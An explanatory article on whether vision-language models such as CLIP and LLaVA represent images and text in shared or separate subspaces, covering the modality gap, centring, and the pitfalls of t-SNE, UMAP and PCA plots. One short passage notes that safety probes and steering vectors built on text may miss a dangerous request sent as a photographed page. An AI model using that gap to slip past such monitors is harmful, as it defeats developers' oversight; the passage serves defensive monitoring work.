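# Do vision-language models represent images and text in shared or separate subspaces? The evidence and how to test it

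## How images and text enter a model, and what "shared" and "disjoint" mean

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input. Some VLMs find the photograph that fits a description, and others answer questions about a photograph in full sentences. Both kinds first turn images and text into vectors, which are lists of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers. Image and text vectors have the same size so that the network can compare or mix them, but a photograph of a dog and the word "dog" can still produce different patterns of numbers. How to ask whether the patterns match depends on how the network produces the vectors, which differs between the two most common designs, the dual encoder and the adapter VLM.

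### One photograph and one sentence, followed through two designs

A dual encoder has one network for images and another for text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the best-known one, CLIP, on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. CLIP's image encoder reduces an image, such as a photograph of a dog on a lawn, to a single vector. Its text encoder, a transformer (the layered architecture behind today's language models), processes a sentence such as "a dog on grass" and keeps only the vector at the end-of-sentence marker. Two learned matrices give both vectors the same number of entries, and a last step rescales each to length 1, producing x for the image and y for the text. Their dot product x·y (the sum of their entry-by-entry products) measures how similar they are.

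Training works on batches of 32,768 pairs. For photograph i, the loss, which is the quantity that training pushes down, is

−log [ exp(xᵢ·yᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢ·yⱼ/τ) ]

where j runs over all captions in the batch and τ is a learned number that sets how sharply differences in similarity count. A mirror-image term ranks the photographs for each caption. The loss falls when the dog photograph is more similar to "a dog on grass" than to the other 32,767 captions, and that is only a comparison. Suppose someone adds the same vector c to every caption vector. Each xᵢ·yⱼ then changes by xᵢ·c, which is the same for every caption j, so the fraction stays where it was. If c is also perpendicular to all the differences between photographs, the mirror-image term stays put too. (The rescaling to length 1 makes this approximate.) A dual encoder can therefore match pairs very well while x and y sit far apart.

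An adapter VLM connects a vision encoder to a language model. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, built the standard example, LLaVA, from CLIP's vision encoder and the language model Vicuna. The encoder cuts the dog photograph into small square patches and returns one vector per patch. A small trained connector then maps these patch vectors, Z, to image tokens, H, which are vectors of the same size as the language model's word vectors. In the original LLaVA, the connector is a single matrix W, so H = W·Z. In the later LLaVA-1.5, according to *X-LLaVA* (2024), the connector turns 576 patch vectors of 1,024 numbers into 576 image tokens of 5,120 numbers. The model splits the sentence into word pieces and looks each one up in a table, which gives a handful of text tokens, also of 5,120 numbers.

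Image tokens and text tokens then stand side by side in one sequence and pass through the same layers. At each position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to:

h after the layer = h before the layer + what the layer computed

In an adapter VLM, the same weights thus process a patch of dog fur and the word "dog" at every layer of the language model. The question of whether images and text share codes therefore arises after each layer, rather than only at the output as in a dual encoder, and the answer may change from layer to layer.

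Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. In the first, they trained only W, using 595,000 image–caption pairs and a loss that measured how well the language model predicted the caption. In the second, they trained both W and the language model on 158,000 sample instructions and answers. Neither loss directly compares image tokens with text tokens, so any similarity between them must arise indirectly. *Implicit Multimodal Alignment* (2024) reports that image and text tokens lie in different narrow cones inside a language model, but grow more similar without an objective that rewards similarity.

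Other designs change where image representations can be examined. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (Suharitdamrong, Alex and colleagues, 2026) compares LLaVA's layout with models that inject image information at each layer. In those models, the sequence holds only text tokens, and a separate connector at each layer supplies newly mapped image vectors for the text tokens to draw on. The image vectors bypass the residual stream, so there is no image token to follow from layer to layer, and the image vectors at neighbouring layers differ abruptly. Another family, which includes Chameleon and Emu3, converts images into discrete codes that have their own rows in the same lookup table as the word pieces. *Mind the Gap No More* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) argues that using one vocabulary removes the separation between modalities at every layer. Its proof assumes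 that the rows for both modalities are drawn from a single distribution, but training can make their distributions differ. The paper's experiments used DNA and text, so they don't test the claim for images.

### Directions, features and subspaces

A vector of 5,120 numbers is a point in a space of 5,120 dimensions. A *direction* in that space is a vector v of length 1, and the amount of an activation h (any vector inside the network) that lies along it is

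v·h = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + v_d h_d.

A *feature* is a direction whose amount tracks one property of the input. For a dog feature, v·h ≈ α·(how much dog there is) + β, with α and β fixed numbers. A *subspace* is the set of all weighted sums a₁v₁ + … + a_k v_k of some chosen directions, as a tabletop is the set of all points reachable by moving along two of its edges. The *linear representation hypothesis* puts these together and holds that an activation is roughly a constant plus a sum of features, each at its own strength:

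h ≈ b + x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + x₃v₃ + …

How far this holds is an open question. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, but the strong version has clear counterexamples. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, for instance, represent the days of the week on a circle, which takes a two-dimensional subspace. The survey also describes a small transformer, trained on the board game Othello, that seemed to have no good linear code for black and white stones. Linear classifiers reached only 62–75% accuracy at telling the colors apart, but 99% when the labels were changed to "my stone" and "your stone". So when a search for a direction fails, including a search for features common to images and text, the researchers may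 just have looked for the wrong property.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that researchers use "direction" for both a displacement v that is added to an activation and a probe w that reads an activation h by computing w·h. Let h be the vector for some content given as text, and suppose the same content given as an image has the vector Ah + t, where A is an invertible matrix and t is a fixed offset. The displacement then becomes Av, with no dependence on t. The probe has to become A⁻ᵀw (the inverse transpose of A times w), with its threshold adjusted for the offset. The two rules agree if A is a pure rotation, but not if it stretches the space.

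Images and text have a *shared* code if A leaves the content directions unchanged and only t differs, so that the same direction carries the same content in both modalities. Their code is merely *alignable* if A rotates the content directions. The two modalities then arrange their content alike, but getting from one to the other requires a learned map.

### Five claims behind one word

"Images and text occupy disjoint subspaces" can assert at least five things.

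| Claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Separate clouds | A flat boundary has the image vectors on one side and the text vectors on the other |
| Separate subspaces | With each modality's mean subtracted, no direction lies both in the subspace of the image vectors and in that of the text vectors |
| No common features | No feature of the model rises with the same property in images and in text |
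| Alignable, not shared | A learned map carries one code onto the other, but it turns the directions |
| Separate use | Later layers process the two with different components, or to different effect |

Separate clouds are the easiest of these to demonstrate and imply none of the others. Zhang, Sui and Yeung-Levy (2024), in *Connect, Collapse, Corrupt*, relate a CLIP image vector x to its caption's vector y by x − y = c + ε, where c is a constant vector perpendicular to the directions along which content varies, and ε is noise. Without the noise, every image vector would be its caption's vector plus c. A linear classifier could then tell images from text perfectly along c, even though the two would share every content direction. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) reports that a linear classifier does separate real CLIP image and text vectors perfectly.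 Successful training can even force the clouds apart. *Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss* (2025), a theoretical study of dual encoders, considers at least d + 2 pairs of d-dimensional vectors in which every match has a positive dot product and every mismatch a negative one. Under these conditions, a flat boundary exists that separates all the vectors of one modality from all but at most d vectors of the other.

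The claim that images and text occupy separate subspaces is much stronger, and it rules out a shared code. If one direction represented "dog" in both modalities, adding a dog to the scene would move both the image vector and the text vector along that direction, so the direction would lie in both subspaces. The image and text clouds can still meet when their subspaces are separate, just as two sticks crossed at their midpoints touch while pointing in different directions. In practice, separation is a matter of degree. Noise gives each modality a little variation in nearly every direction, so researchers compare the directions along which each one varies most.

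A model can represent images and text in separate subspaces and still have features that respond to both. If images represent "dog" along one direction and text represents it along a perpendicular one, a neuron that reads the sum of the two directions responds to dogs in either form. An analyst can always construct such a sum when the subspaces are separate and each modality has its own readable dog direction, so the existence of a direction that responds to both proves very little. A claim that the modalities share features is informative only if it concerns features that the model itself computes or uses.

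A model can lack common features without having separate subspaces. For example, one axis could carry "dog" in images and "car" in text, while a second axis does the reverse. Both modalities then fill the same plane and their clouds can overlap completely, but no direction tracks dogs alone in both. Swapping the two axes in one modality makes the two modalities match, so the code is alignable. A code can therefore be "alignable, not shared" without separate clouds or separate subspaces. A model without common features may also lack an alignable code, because one modality may not contain the information or may arrange it differently.

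The fifth claim, separate use, implies the least about the vectors. A model processes identical vectors in identical contexts the same way, so a difference in use means that something differs beforehand, but a constant offset or a different neighbouring token could be enough. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, looked for the smallest sets of attention heads and neurons that carry out a task in three adapter VLMs, once with the content as an image and once as text. The two sets shared only 18% of their components on average. Yet the parts that process the question and produce the answer could be swapped between modalities with little loss, while the parts that process the image or text content could not. Different components can therefore do the same job, so "separate use" could mean either that the components differ or that their functions do.

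Separate clouds also don't imply separate use. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) splits each CLIP-style vector into an amount β along the gap direction and a remainder perpendicular to it. The similarity score of a photograph and a caption is then the dot product of the remainders plus β(photograph) × β(caption). When the model ranks captions for one photograph and all captions have about the same β, the second term adds the same amount to every score, so the ranking doesn't change. But in a search through a mixed pool of photographs and captions, that term can rank all items of one modality above all items of the other.

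All five claims also depend on where in the network they are applied. Lee and colleagues argue that a statement about linear representations must name a model, layer, feature definition and dataset before it can be tested, and the same is true of a claim that two codes are "disjoint". Two codes that share nothing at layer 3 may coincide by layer 20, because a layer can translate one into the other.

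### Two meanings of "modality gap"

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, introduced the term *modality gap* for the separation between the clouds of image and text vectors. They measured it as the distance between the mean image vector and the mean text vector. They also found the gap in untrained encoders with random weights, which is a good reason not to read much into the gap.

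Other papers use "modality gap" to mean the accuracy a model loses when content is given as an image instead of typed text. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) reports a loss of 1.6 percentage points for Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview and 11.7 for GPT-5.2. In *TokenSwap* (2026), which replaces words in a question with pictures, the loss grows from 13.5 points with one picture to about 20 with more. In *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026), Sun, Yuan and colleagues tested seven models and traced most of the loss to a change in behaviour. When given an image of the text, the models wrote answers 5 to 19 times shorter and skipped the working. Changing only the font changed accuracy by up to 47 points. None of these results requires a particular arrangement of image and text vectors, and a model that keeps the two far apart could in principle lose no accuracy. From here on, *modality gap* means only the geometric separation.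 The difference in performance is the *accuracy gap*, the term Nikankin and colleagues use.

### Why the answer matters

Developers can monitor a model with a linear probe on its activations h. For example, a probe can flag a request as dangerous when w·h + b exceeds zero. They can also change the model's behaviour with a steering vector, which they add to the activations as the model runs. They might build both from text, and a user might then send a dangerous request as a photograph of a written page.

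If image vectors differ from text vectors only by an offset t, every image's probe score shifts by w·t. The probe still ranks images correctly, but it may flag all of them or none until the developers reset the threshold. The steering vector still points the right way. If the code is only alignable, changing the threshold won't help, and the developers have to translate both tools or rebuild them on images. If later layers use image tokens differently, the steering vector may move an activation as intended without changing the output.

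There is some encouraging evidence for dual encoders. Zhang and colleagues trained captioning networks on text vectors alone, then gave them image vectors. Subtracting each modality's mean and adding noise during training made the networks work markedly better on images. *TextME* (2026) uses the same subtraction to apply networks trained on text to other modalities. Both results concern an encoder's single output vector, where one offset accounts for much of the difference between modalities. They don't show what happens to a probe or a steering vector in the middle layers of an adapter VLM.

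## Measured distances between image and text representations

The most direct way to compare image and text vectors is to measure how far apart they are. Researchers can do this on the full vectors, which have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, before any plotting. They mostly use the difference of means, cosine similarity and the modality probe.

### What the measurements compute

For N image vectors xᵢ with mean x̄ and N text vectors yᵢ with mean ȳ, the *difference of means* is Δ = x̄ − ȳ. Its length ‖Δ‖ is the usual measure of the modality gap. For vectors of length 1, as in CLIP, ‖Δ‖ ranges from 0, when the means coincide, to 2, when all the image vectors are at one point on the unit sphere and all the text vectors are at the opposite point.

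*Cosine similarity* is the dot product of two vectors after rescaling both to length 1. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Researchers average it over pairs within one modality and over pairs that cross modalities. For vectors of length 1, the average of xᵢ·yⱼ over all pairs is exactly x̄·ȳ, and the same holds within each modality, so

‖Δ‖² = average cosine among images + average cosine among texts − 2 × average cosine between images and texts.

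The averages within a modality include each vector's cosine with itself, which hardly matters in a large sample. Differences between individual photographs cancel out in these averages. A low average cosine between images and texts therefore means that the image mean and the text mean point in different directions, but the direction for "dog" could still be the same in both modalities.

The *modality probe* is a linear classifier that distinguishes image vectors from text vectors by checking whether w·h exceeds a threshold b. Perfect accuracy means a flat boundary separates the two sets. Accuracy has to be measured on vectors held out of training, because a linear classifier in d dimensions can fit almost any labelling of up to d + 1 points, even a random one.

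### The cone effect

CLIP-style dual encoders still often show a pronounced gap between image and text vectors, according to *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026). Liang and colleagues offered the first explanation in 2022 after looking at each encoder separately. They ran 5,000 image–caption pairs through trained networks and computed the cosine between every two vectors from the same network. The average was 0.56 for an image classifier (a ResNet), 0.47 for CLIP's image encoder and 0.51 for its text encoder. Random directions in 512 dimensions would average about 0. Even the lowest cosine was positive in all three networks, so each network's vectors fill only a narrow cone, a pattern called the *cone effect*.

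The cone appears even without training. In a ResNet with random weights, the average cosine was 0.99, and cones also appeared when the input was random noise. Liang and colleagues traced the effect to the non-linear step that follows each layer's matrix multiplication. Random networks without this step showed little of the effect, while a network with only two layers and a sigmoid, which squeezes every number into the range from 0 to 1, reached an average cosine of 0.99. They also proved that a random layer that replaces negative numbers with zero very probably increases the cosine between two vectors, unless the vectors already point in almost the same direction.

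The cone's direction depends on the network's random initial weights. When Liang and colleagues initialised one network 25 times and fed it the same data each time, they got 25 distinct cones. A dual encoder has two networks with different random weights, so it starts with two cones and a gap between them, even if both networks receive photographs. An untrained network has no dog feature for images and text to share, so a gap caused by initialisation is not evidence about whether the two modalities share a subspace.

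The width of the cone also depends on the data. *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision–Language Embeddings* (Restrepo, Martins and colleagues, 2026) measures it by the length of the mean vector, which is 0 when unit vectors spread evenly and 1 when they all point the same way. For CLIP's image vectors, the length was 0.69 on everyday photographs and 0.97 on chest X-rays. The mean vector therefore partly reflects content that all the inputs share, such as being a chest X-ray.

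### Why training leaves a gap

Random weights explain the initial gap but not why training fails to close it. Liang and colleagues trained two small CLIP models from scratch. In one, the gap started at the ordinary 1.19 and ended at 1.30. In the other, they first rotated the text vectors onto the image vectors, which cut the starting gap to 0.04, but training widened it to 0.75. So the contrastive loss can produce a gap on its own, though the starting point affects its size.

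They then measured the loss as they moved the trained CLIP model's image and text embeddings towards each other, starting from its gap of 0.82. At CLIP's own temperature τ of 1/100, narrowing the gap raised the loss. At higher temperatures this increase disappeared, and fine-tuning CLIP at a temperature of 1/10 or 1 greatly reduced or closed the gap. In a simulation with six image–text pairs on a sphere, narrowing the gap raised the loss only when two of the pairs were mismatched, with each image closer to the other's caption than to its own.

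The geometry suggests why mismatches have this effect. If an image vector of length 1 has a component β along the gap direction, only √(1 − β²) of its length remains for content, and the same is true of a caption vector. Moving the image and caption vectors apart therefore shrinks all differences between similarities, much as a higher temperature would. At a low temperature, the loss is very large when a wrong caption scores above the right one, and smaller differences reduce that loss. *Explaining and Mitigating the Modality Gap in Contrastive Multimodal Learning* (2024) develops the theory of how mismatched pairs and temperature produce the gap.

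Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe, in *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024), attribute the gap to the contrastive loss rather than to any difference between images and text. They simulated an ideal case without the causes that earlier work had proposed, including separate starting cones, and still found a gap at the end of training. They therefore prefer the name "contrastive gap".

In *Two Effects, One Trigger*, Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) instead attribute the gap mainly to the data. A photograph contains far more detail than its caption mentions, and the image encoder has no information about which details the caption includes. That limits how similar the representations of a photograph and its caption can become. Once training reaches this limit, it can lower the loss further only by making mismatched pairs less similar. The CLIP loss does this by pushing images away from texts but never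 from other images, which, on this account, produces the gap.

The researchers tested this with pictures of handwritten digits that varied in five attributes, including colour, size and thickness. They changed only how many attributes the captions named. The gap shrank as the captions named more attributes, and it closed when they named all five, even in models that started with a large gap. On real data, they trained three CLIP models, one with full captions, one with half of each caption removed and one with three quarters removed. Fuller captions again gave a smaller gap. They then continued training the full-caption model on the shortest captions, which make the right match more uncertain. The gap grew much more when they froze the temperature than when training could adjust it. This fits the geometry above, in which a gap can have the same effect as a higher temperature.

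The last two accounts conflict as general claims, because in one the gap exists under ideal conditions and in the other full information closes it. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists these explanations alongside insufficient training and notes that most of them rest on examples with few data pairs. The evidence for information imbalance is the strongest, since Schrodi and colleagues changed the captions while holding the images fixed and saw the same trend in synthetic and real data. But their gap closed completely only in small models with a vocabulary of 28 words, trained for 200 passes through the data. Imbalance may determine the size of the gap in CLIP without being its only cause.

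None of these mechanisms requires separate codes for content that images and captions share. Information imbalance does predict some image-only features, for details that captions leave out, but it gives no reason to expect two different codes for a shared concept like "dog".

### What happens when researchers move the clouds

Narrowing the gap does not always give the best classification accuracy, though we would expect it to if the gap kept images and text from sharing content. Liang and colleagues shifted CLIP's vectors along Δ by various amounts, rescaled them to length 1 and tested classification. The best shift on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, widened the gap and raised accuracy from 90.1% to 90.8%. On the satellite images of EuroSAT, the best shift narrowed the gap and raised accuracy from 54.1% to 56.5%. Both gains are small and come from the best of a range of shifts, so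 they may partly be luck. Widening the gap from 0.82 to 0.97 also made CLIP slightly less likely to give photographs of faces an offensive label, for every ethnic group tested.

The small change in accuracy is expected, because adding the same vector to every caption changes a photograph's similarity to each caption by the same amount. Shifting the photograph too can reorder the captions only through the rescaling or through differences between captions along the gap direction. The shift doesn't change the components in other directions, where most of the content could lie.

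Comparisons between models also don't settle whether a smaller gap improves performance. Across 98 dual encoders, Schrodi and colleagues found that models with a larger gap tended to perform slightly better, but model size and embedding size were more strongly related to performance. They then compared only models with the same training data, using a measure of the gap that accounts for the spread of the image and text embeddings. In seven of these ten comparisons, a larger gap went with worse performance, but only two of the seven results were statistically significant, as was one of the three in the opposite direction. Schrodi and colleagues conclude that a smaller gap probably helps, but these results are too mixed to support that conclusion.

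The same team also found that the gap in CLIP is concentrated in a few coordinates. Most coordinates have similar means in both modalities, and two are enough to separate images from texts perfectly. Zeroing the coordinates whose means differ most narrowed the gap, but accuracy dropped sharply before partly recovering as more were zeroed. These coordinates have large values, so removing one and rescaling the rest changes which vectors are similar. In a small worked example, the right caption scores 0.995 and a wrong one 0.975, but after the largest coordinate is removed, the right caption scores 0.822 and the wrong one 0.917.

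Restrepo and colleagues report a more favourable result. They shifted image and text vectors towards each other, concatenated them and trained a linear classifier on the combined vectors, for tasks such as diagnosing disease from a scan and a report. Partly closing the gap improved accuracy across their eight datasets, while closing it fully sometimes reduced accuracy slightly. But a constant shift alone does not change what a linear classifier can learn, because adjusting the classifier's threshold has the same effect. The gains must come from the rescaling after the shift or from easier training, so they are poor evidence that the gap had been hiding content common to images and text.

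### Image and text tokens inside a language model

An adapter VLM has no loss that compares images with captions, so explanations based on contrastive training don't apply to its language model. *Implicit Multimodal Alignment* (Shukor and Cord, 2024) reported that image and text tokens grow more similar anyway. The study used language models of up to 7 billion parameters and kept their weights frozen. Because the language models had never adapted to images, Shukor and Cord attribute the convergence mostly to their architecture. They left open whether it would hold for larger models.

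More recent models also clearly separate images and text at the input to the language model. *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2026) examined three models with up to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Gemma-3 families. It sampled one image token and one text token, before the first layer, from each of 200 image–caption pairs per dataset. The average cosine similarity was 0.21 within a modality and 0.02 across modalities. By the formula above, this corresponds to a gap of about 0.6 between vectors of length 1. A probe trained to identify a vector's modality was 100% accurate for every model and dataset. This accuracy was measured by cross-validation, on vectors left out of the probe's training, because perfect accuracy on the training data would be uninformative with only 400 vectors in a space of several thousand dimensions.

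The difference between the modalities can be useful to the model. Hua and colleagues showed models an image with a caption that described something else, then asked what the image showed or what the caption said. Normally, markers in the input label the two parts. When the researchers removed or swapped the markers, the models still reported the requested source more often than the other. Answers about the image stayed accurate, while answers about the caption fell to about chance. So image tokens are recognisable without a label. The experiment doesn't establish that the models rely on the direction the probe found. But a model that has to keep track of where information came from needs some difference between the modalities, even if it represents a concept such as "dog" identically in both.

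Whether image and text representations stay separate in later layers seems to depend on how images enter the model. Suharitdamrong and colleagues trained models with the same data and vision encoder, but put image tokens into the sequence in some and injected image vectors at each layer in others. With image tokens in the sequence, the two modalities formed separate cones in the middle layers, and the cones merged towards the end. With both injection methods tested, the modalities stayed separate at every layer.

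These findings come from projections onto three dimensions, mainly in a model with half a billion parameters, and the evidence that some cones stay apart is stronger than the evidence that others merge. If a flat boundary separates two cones in a linear projection, it extends to a boundary that separates them in the full space, so the cones that stay apart in the projections are also apart in the full space. But cones that overlap in three dimensions may still be separate in another dimension. Showing that they merge would require measuring ‖Δ‖ or training a modality probe on the full vectors at each layer.

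Even so, one of the injection methods in the comparison came close to the token design in overall performance, though it did much worse at reading text in images and on video. This method lets text tokens attend to image vectors through the language model's existing attention. A language model can evidently use image vectors that never join the cluster of text vectors.

### Does one shared vocabulary remove the gap?

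Li and colleagues claim that the gap between image and text representations shrinks to zero at every layer as the vocabularies grow. They define the gap as the distance between the two means divided by the typical spread within a modality, which prevents models with longer vectors from appearing to have larger gaps. If all rows of the lookup table come from one distribution, as they assume, the two means differ only by chance, and this difference shrinks to zero with larger vocabularies. They then argue that no later layer can reopen a gap of zero.

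That last step assumes that a layer's mean output equals its output for the mean input, which is wrong for a non-linear layer. Suppose one modality consists of the numbers −1 and 1 and the other of −2 and 2. Both means are 0, but after a layer that replaces negative numbers with zero, they are 0.5 and 1. Equal means at the input therefore don't guarantee equal means after later layers, unless the two distributions also have the same shape.

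The experiment does not meet the proof's first assumption either. Li and colleagues added 15,625 new rows for pieces of DNA to a language model whose text rows had already been trained, so the two sets of rows did not start from the same distribution. They found a much smaller initial gap than in comparable models with a separate DNA encoder, and it stayed small through the layers. However, they measured the gap after projecting the vectors onto the two directions of greatest variation, so they would have missed any separation along a third direction.

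A single table may well reduce the gap, but the evidence does not establish that the gap is "zero at every layer". A fair test on images, which the paper leaves to future research, would run a modality probe on the full vectors at each layer of a model such as Chameleon or Emu3. The test set should contain only image codes and word pieces absent from the probe's training set, because otherwise the probe could succeed by memorising individual rows.

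### What subtracting the means leaves behind

A modality probe can succeed using a single direction. In a hypothetical model with 5,120 coordinates, every photograph matches its caption exactly in the first 5,119, and the last is +1 for images and −1 for text. The probe scores 100%. If the captions' first 5,119 coordinates were replaced with an unrelated code that has the same average, the probe would still score 100% and the difference of means would not change, even though images and text would then share none of their content directions instead of all of them.

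The obvious remedy is *mean-centring*, which subtracts from each vector the mean of its own modality:

x̃ᵢ = xᵢ − x̄ and ỹᵢ = yᵢ − ȳ.

Suppose, as before, that an image vector is related to the text vector for the same content by x = Ay + t, where A is a matrix and t a fixed offset. Averaging gives x̄ = Aȳ + t, and subtracting this from the first equation gives

x̃ = Aỹ.

Centring removes the offset, which is the part of the difference that ‖Δ‖ measures, but leaves the matrix in place. The centred vectors therefore coincide if the code is shared and still differ if it is merely alignable, so whether features are shared depends on the difference that remains after centring.

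Differences between individual tokens can account for much of the squared length of a modality's vectors. When vectors have length 1, the average cosine within a modality equals the share of squared length that the mean takes up. Hua and colleagues report a figure of 0.21, which leaves about 79% for differences between tokens. Neither of their average cosines describes those differences.

With matched pairs, a simple comparison does reach this remainder. Subtract the average similarity over all pairs from the average over matched pairs, and what is left is

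average of xᵢ·yᵢ − x̄·ȳ = average of x̃ᵢ·ỹᵢ.

A clearly positive value means that photographs and their captions tend to vary along the same directions. A value of zero is harder to interpret, because a matrix A that rotated every content vector by 90 degrees would also give zero, even though undoing the rotation would align the two representations perfectly. Schrodi and colleagues point out a related limitation of the difference of means, which is zero for two clouds of points that occupy the same region but are rotated relative to each other. In an adapter VLM, researchers must also decide which image token matches which word.

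Centring also makes it impossible for a linear probe to separate the two sets perfectly. If every image scored above b and every text below b, the average image score would be above b and the average text score below it, yet both averages are now 0. The failure of a linear modality probe after centring therefore does not show that images and text share a code. The two means also need to come from matching content. If most of the photographs show dogs while most of the sentences are about cars, Δ includes the difference between dogs and cars, and subtracting the means removes some of the content under study.

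Centring also doesn't give the image and text embeddings similarly shaped distributions. Schrodi and colleagues found that in CLIP, the coordinates that best separate the modalities vary a lot within one modality and hardly at all within the other. Subtracting a constant doesn't change that. Features that respond to only one modality also remain after centring, and researchers who want to close the gap by removing them first need a sparse autoencoder to find them.

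Image and text representations may also differ in how they arrange content. Schrodi and colleagues averaged the vectors for each class of object. For each class, they then ranked the other classes by closeness, once using images and once using texts, and counted how often the two rankings disagreed about which of two classes was closer. For CLIP, the rankings disagreed 34% of the time on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 but about 50% of the time on sets of 100 classes, the rate expected from two unrelated rankings. The count gives distant neighbours the same weight as near ones, so it may hide agreement about the few most similar classes. But an offset can't explain the disagreement, because subtracting the same vector from two images doesn't change the distance between them.

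## What t-SNE, UMAP and PCA plots can and cannot show

Papers on VLMs often show the separation between images and text in a scatter plot, with one point per activation, coloured by modality. When the colours form two separate clusters, these papers tend to conclude that the model represents images and text separately. But the plot reduces each activation from hundreds or thousands of dimensions to two, usually with t-SNE, UMAP or PCA, which discards nearly all of the information. None of these methods is designed to find features, and t-SNE and UMAP don't preserve directions either.

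### How t-SNE builds a map

Van der Maaten and Hinton introduced t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbor embedding) in 2008. The method tries to give each point the same neighbours on the page as it has in the full space. For n activations h₁, …, hₙ, it starts by centring a bell curve on each hᵢ and turning distances into affinities that add up to 1:

p(j|i) = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖hᵢ − hₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²), where k runs over all points except i.

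The width σᵢ differs from point to point. The user chooses a *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of neighbours that should count, and the algorithm adjusts σᵢ until 2^H equals that number, where H is the entropy of the affinities in bits. A point that divides its affinity equally among 30 others has a perplexity of exactly 30. Points in sparse regions therefore get wide bell curves and points in dense regions get narrow ones. Averaging the two affinities of each pair gives

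pᵢⱼ = [p(j|i) + p(i|j)] / 2n.

Each activation also gets a position zᵢ in the plane. There, t-SNE measures affinity with a different curve, taken from Student's t-distribution:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + ‖zₖ − zₗ‖²)⁻¹, with the sum over all pairs k ≠ l.

The curve 1/(1 + d²) falls slowly with distance. At a distance of 3 it is still 0.1, while exp(−d²) is about 0.0001. t-SNE must therefore place a pair with a small affinity far apart on the map to make its qᵢⱼ small enough, which creates much of the white space between clusters.

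The algorithm then moves the points to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly the q's reproduce the p's:

loss = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ).

A term is large when pᵢⱼ is large and qᵢⱼ is small, so tearing neighbours apart costs a lot. Putting strangers side by side costs less, and only because the q's have to add up to 1. The gradient for point i is

4 Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ)(zᵢ − zⱼ) / (1 + ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²),

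so a pair attracts when it is too far apart on the map (pᵢⱼ > qᵢⱼ) and repels when it is too close.

The points usually start at random positions near the centre, where they can block each other's movement. t-SNE therefore begins with *early exaggeration*, which multiplies every pᵢⱼ by a constant to strengthen the attraction. Groups contract into tight clumps that can move past one another. According to *Clustering with t-SNE, Provably* (Linderman and Steinerberger, 2017), the original t-SNE paper used a factor of 4 for the first 50 steps, and a widely used later implementation used 12 for the first 250. With suitable settings, this phase approximates spectral clustering, a family of algorithms that find groups from the eigenvectors of a similarity matrix. Linderman and Steinerberger warn that agreement between spectral clustering and a t-SNE map may therefore be poor confirmation that the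 clusters exist.

t-SNE and UMAP use only the distances between activations, so the axes of their maps have no meaning. The maps cannot show whether a single direction represents "dog" in both images and text.

### PCA and UMAP

Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the mean of all the points, finds the direction along which they vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance perpendicular to it, and so on. A PCA plot usually shows the coordinates along the first two directions. Because the plot is a linear projection, like the three-dimensional projections of Suharitdamrong and colleagues, a gap between the modalities in the plot also exists in the full space, but modalities that overlap in the plot may still be separate there. The direction of the modality gap is often among those with the most variance. With equal numbers of images and texts, an offset Δ between their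 means adds ‖Δ‖²/4 to the variance along its own direction. For the gap of 0.82 that Liang and colleagues measured in CLIP, that is 0.17, and the total variance of vectors of length 1 can't exceed 1, so one direction out of hundreds accounts for at least 17% of the variance. If the first component of a PCA plot separates images from text, the separation may reflect only the difference between their means.

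Like t-SNE, UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) works from neighbours. It links each point to a fixed number of its nearest neighbours and gives the link from i to j the weight exp(−(dᵢⱼ − ρᵢ)/σᵢ), where dᵢⱼ is the distance between them and ρᵢ is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour. It then lays out this network in the plane by pulling linked points together and pushing randomly chosen pairs apart. The nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1, however far away it is, so UMAP plots also adapt to local density. Their axes have no more meaning than those of t-SNE plots.

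### Two toy cases

**Case A: a shared code that looks separate.** Let c = +1 stand for "dog" and c = −1 for "car", and let m and u be perpendicular directions of length 1. Suppose a model represents the two concepts as

image = +5m + cu and text = −5m + cu.

Images and text share the same code but are offset from each other along the direction m. As a result, a photograph of a dog is at a distance of 10 from the word "dog" but only 2 from a photograph of a car.

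With 20 items of each kind (80 points in all) and a perplexity of 30, only 19 other points coincide with a given dog photograph, so t-SNE widens the bell curve until the car photographs also count as neighbours, which happens at σ ≈ 1.1. A car photograph's affinity to the given photograph is then 0.19 times that of another dog photograph, and the affinity of the word "dog" is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁹ times that. The map shows one island of images and one of texts, each with a dog end and a car end. To match the tiny affinity between them, the islands would have to be about a billion units apart. The repulsion becomes negligible long before that, so the width of the gap depends heavily on when the algorithm stops. The text island's dog end may also lie next to either the dog end or the car end of the image island, because the affinities of a dog photograph to "dog" and to "car" are both practically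 zero.

However, a linear probe that computes u·h outputs +1 for every dog and −1 for every car in both images and text, so it transfers from images to text without error.

PCA does better on this example. The variance is 25 along m and 1 along u, so the plot shows the corners of a 10-by-2 rectangle, with dogs on the same side in both modalities. A real model has many other content directions, so the second axis may not be u.

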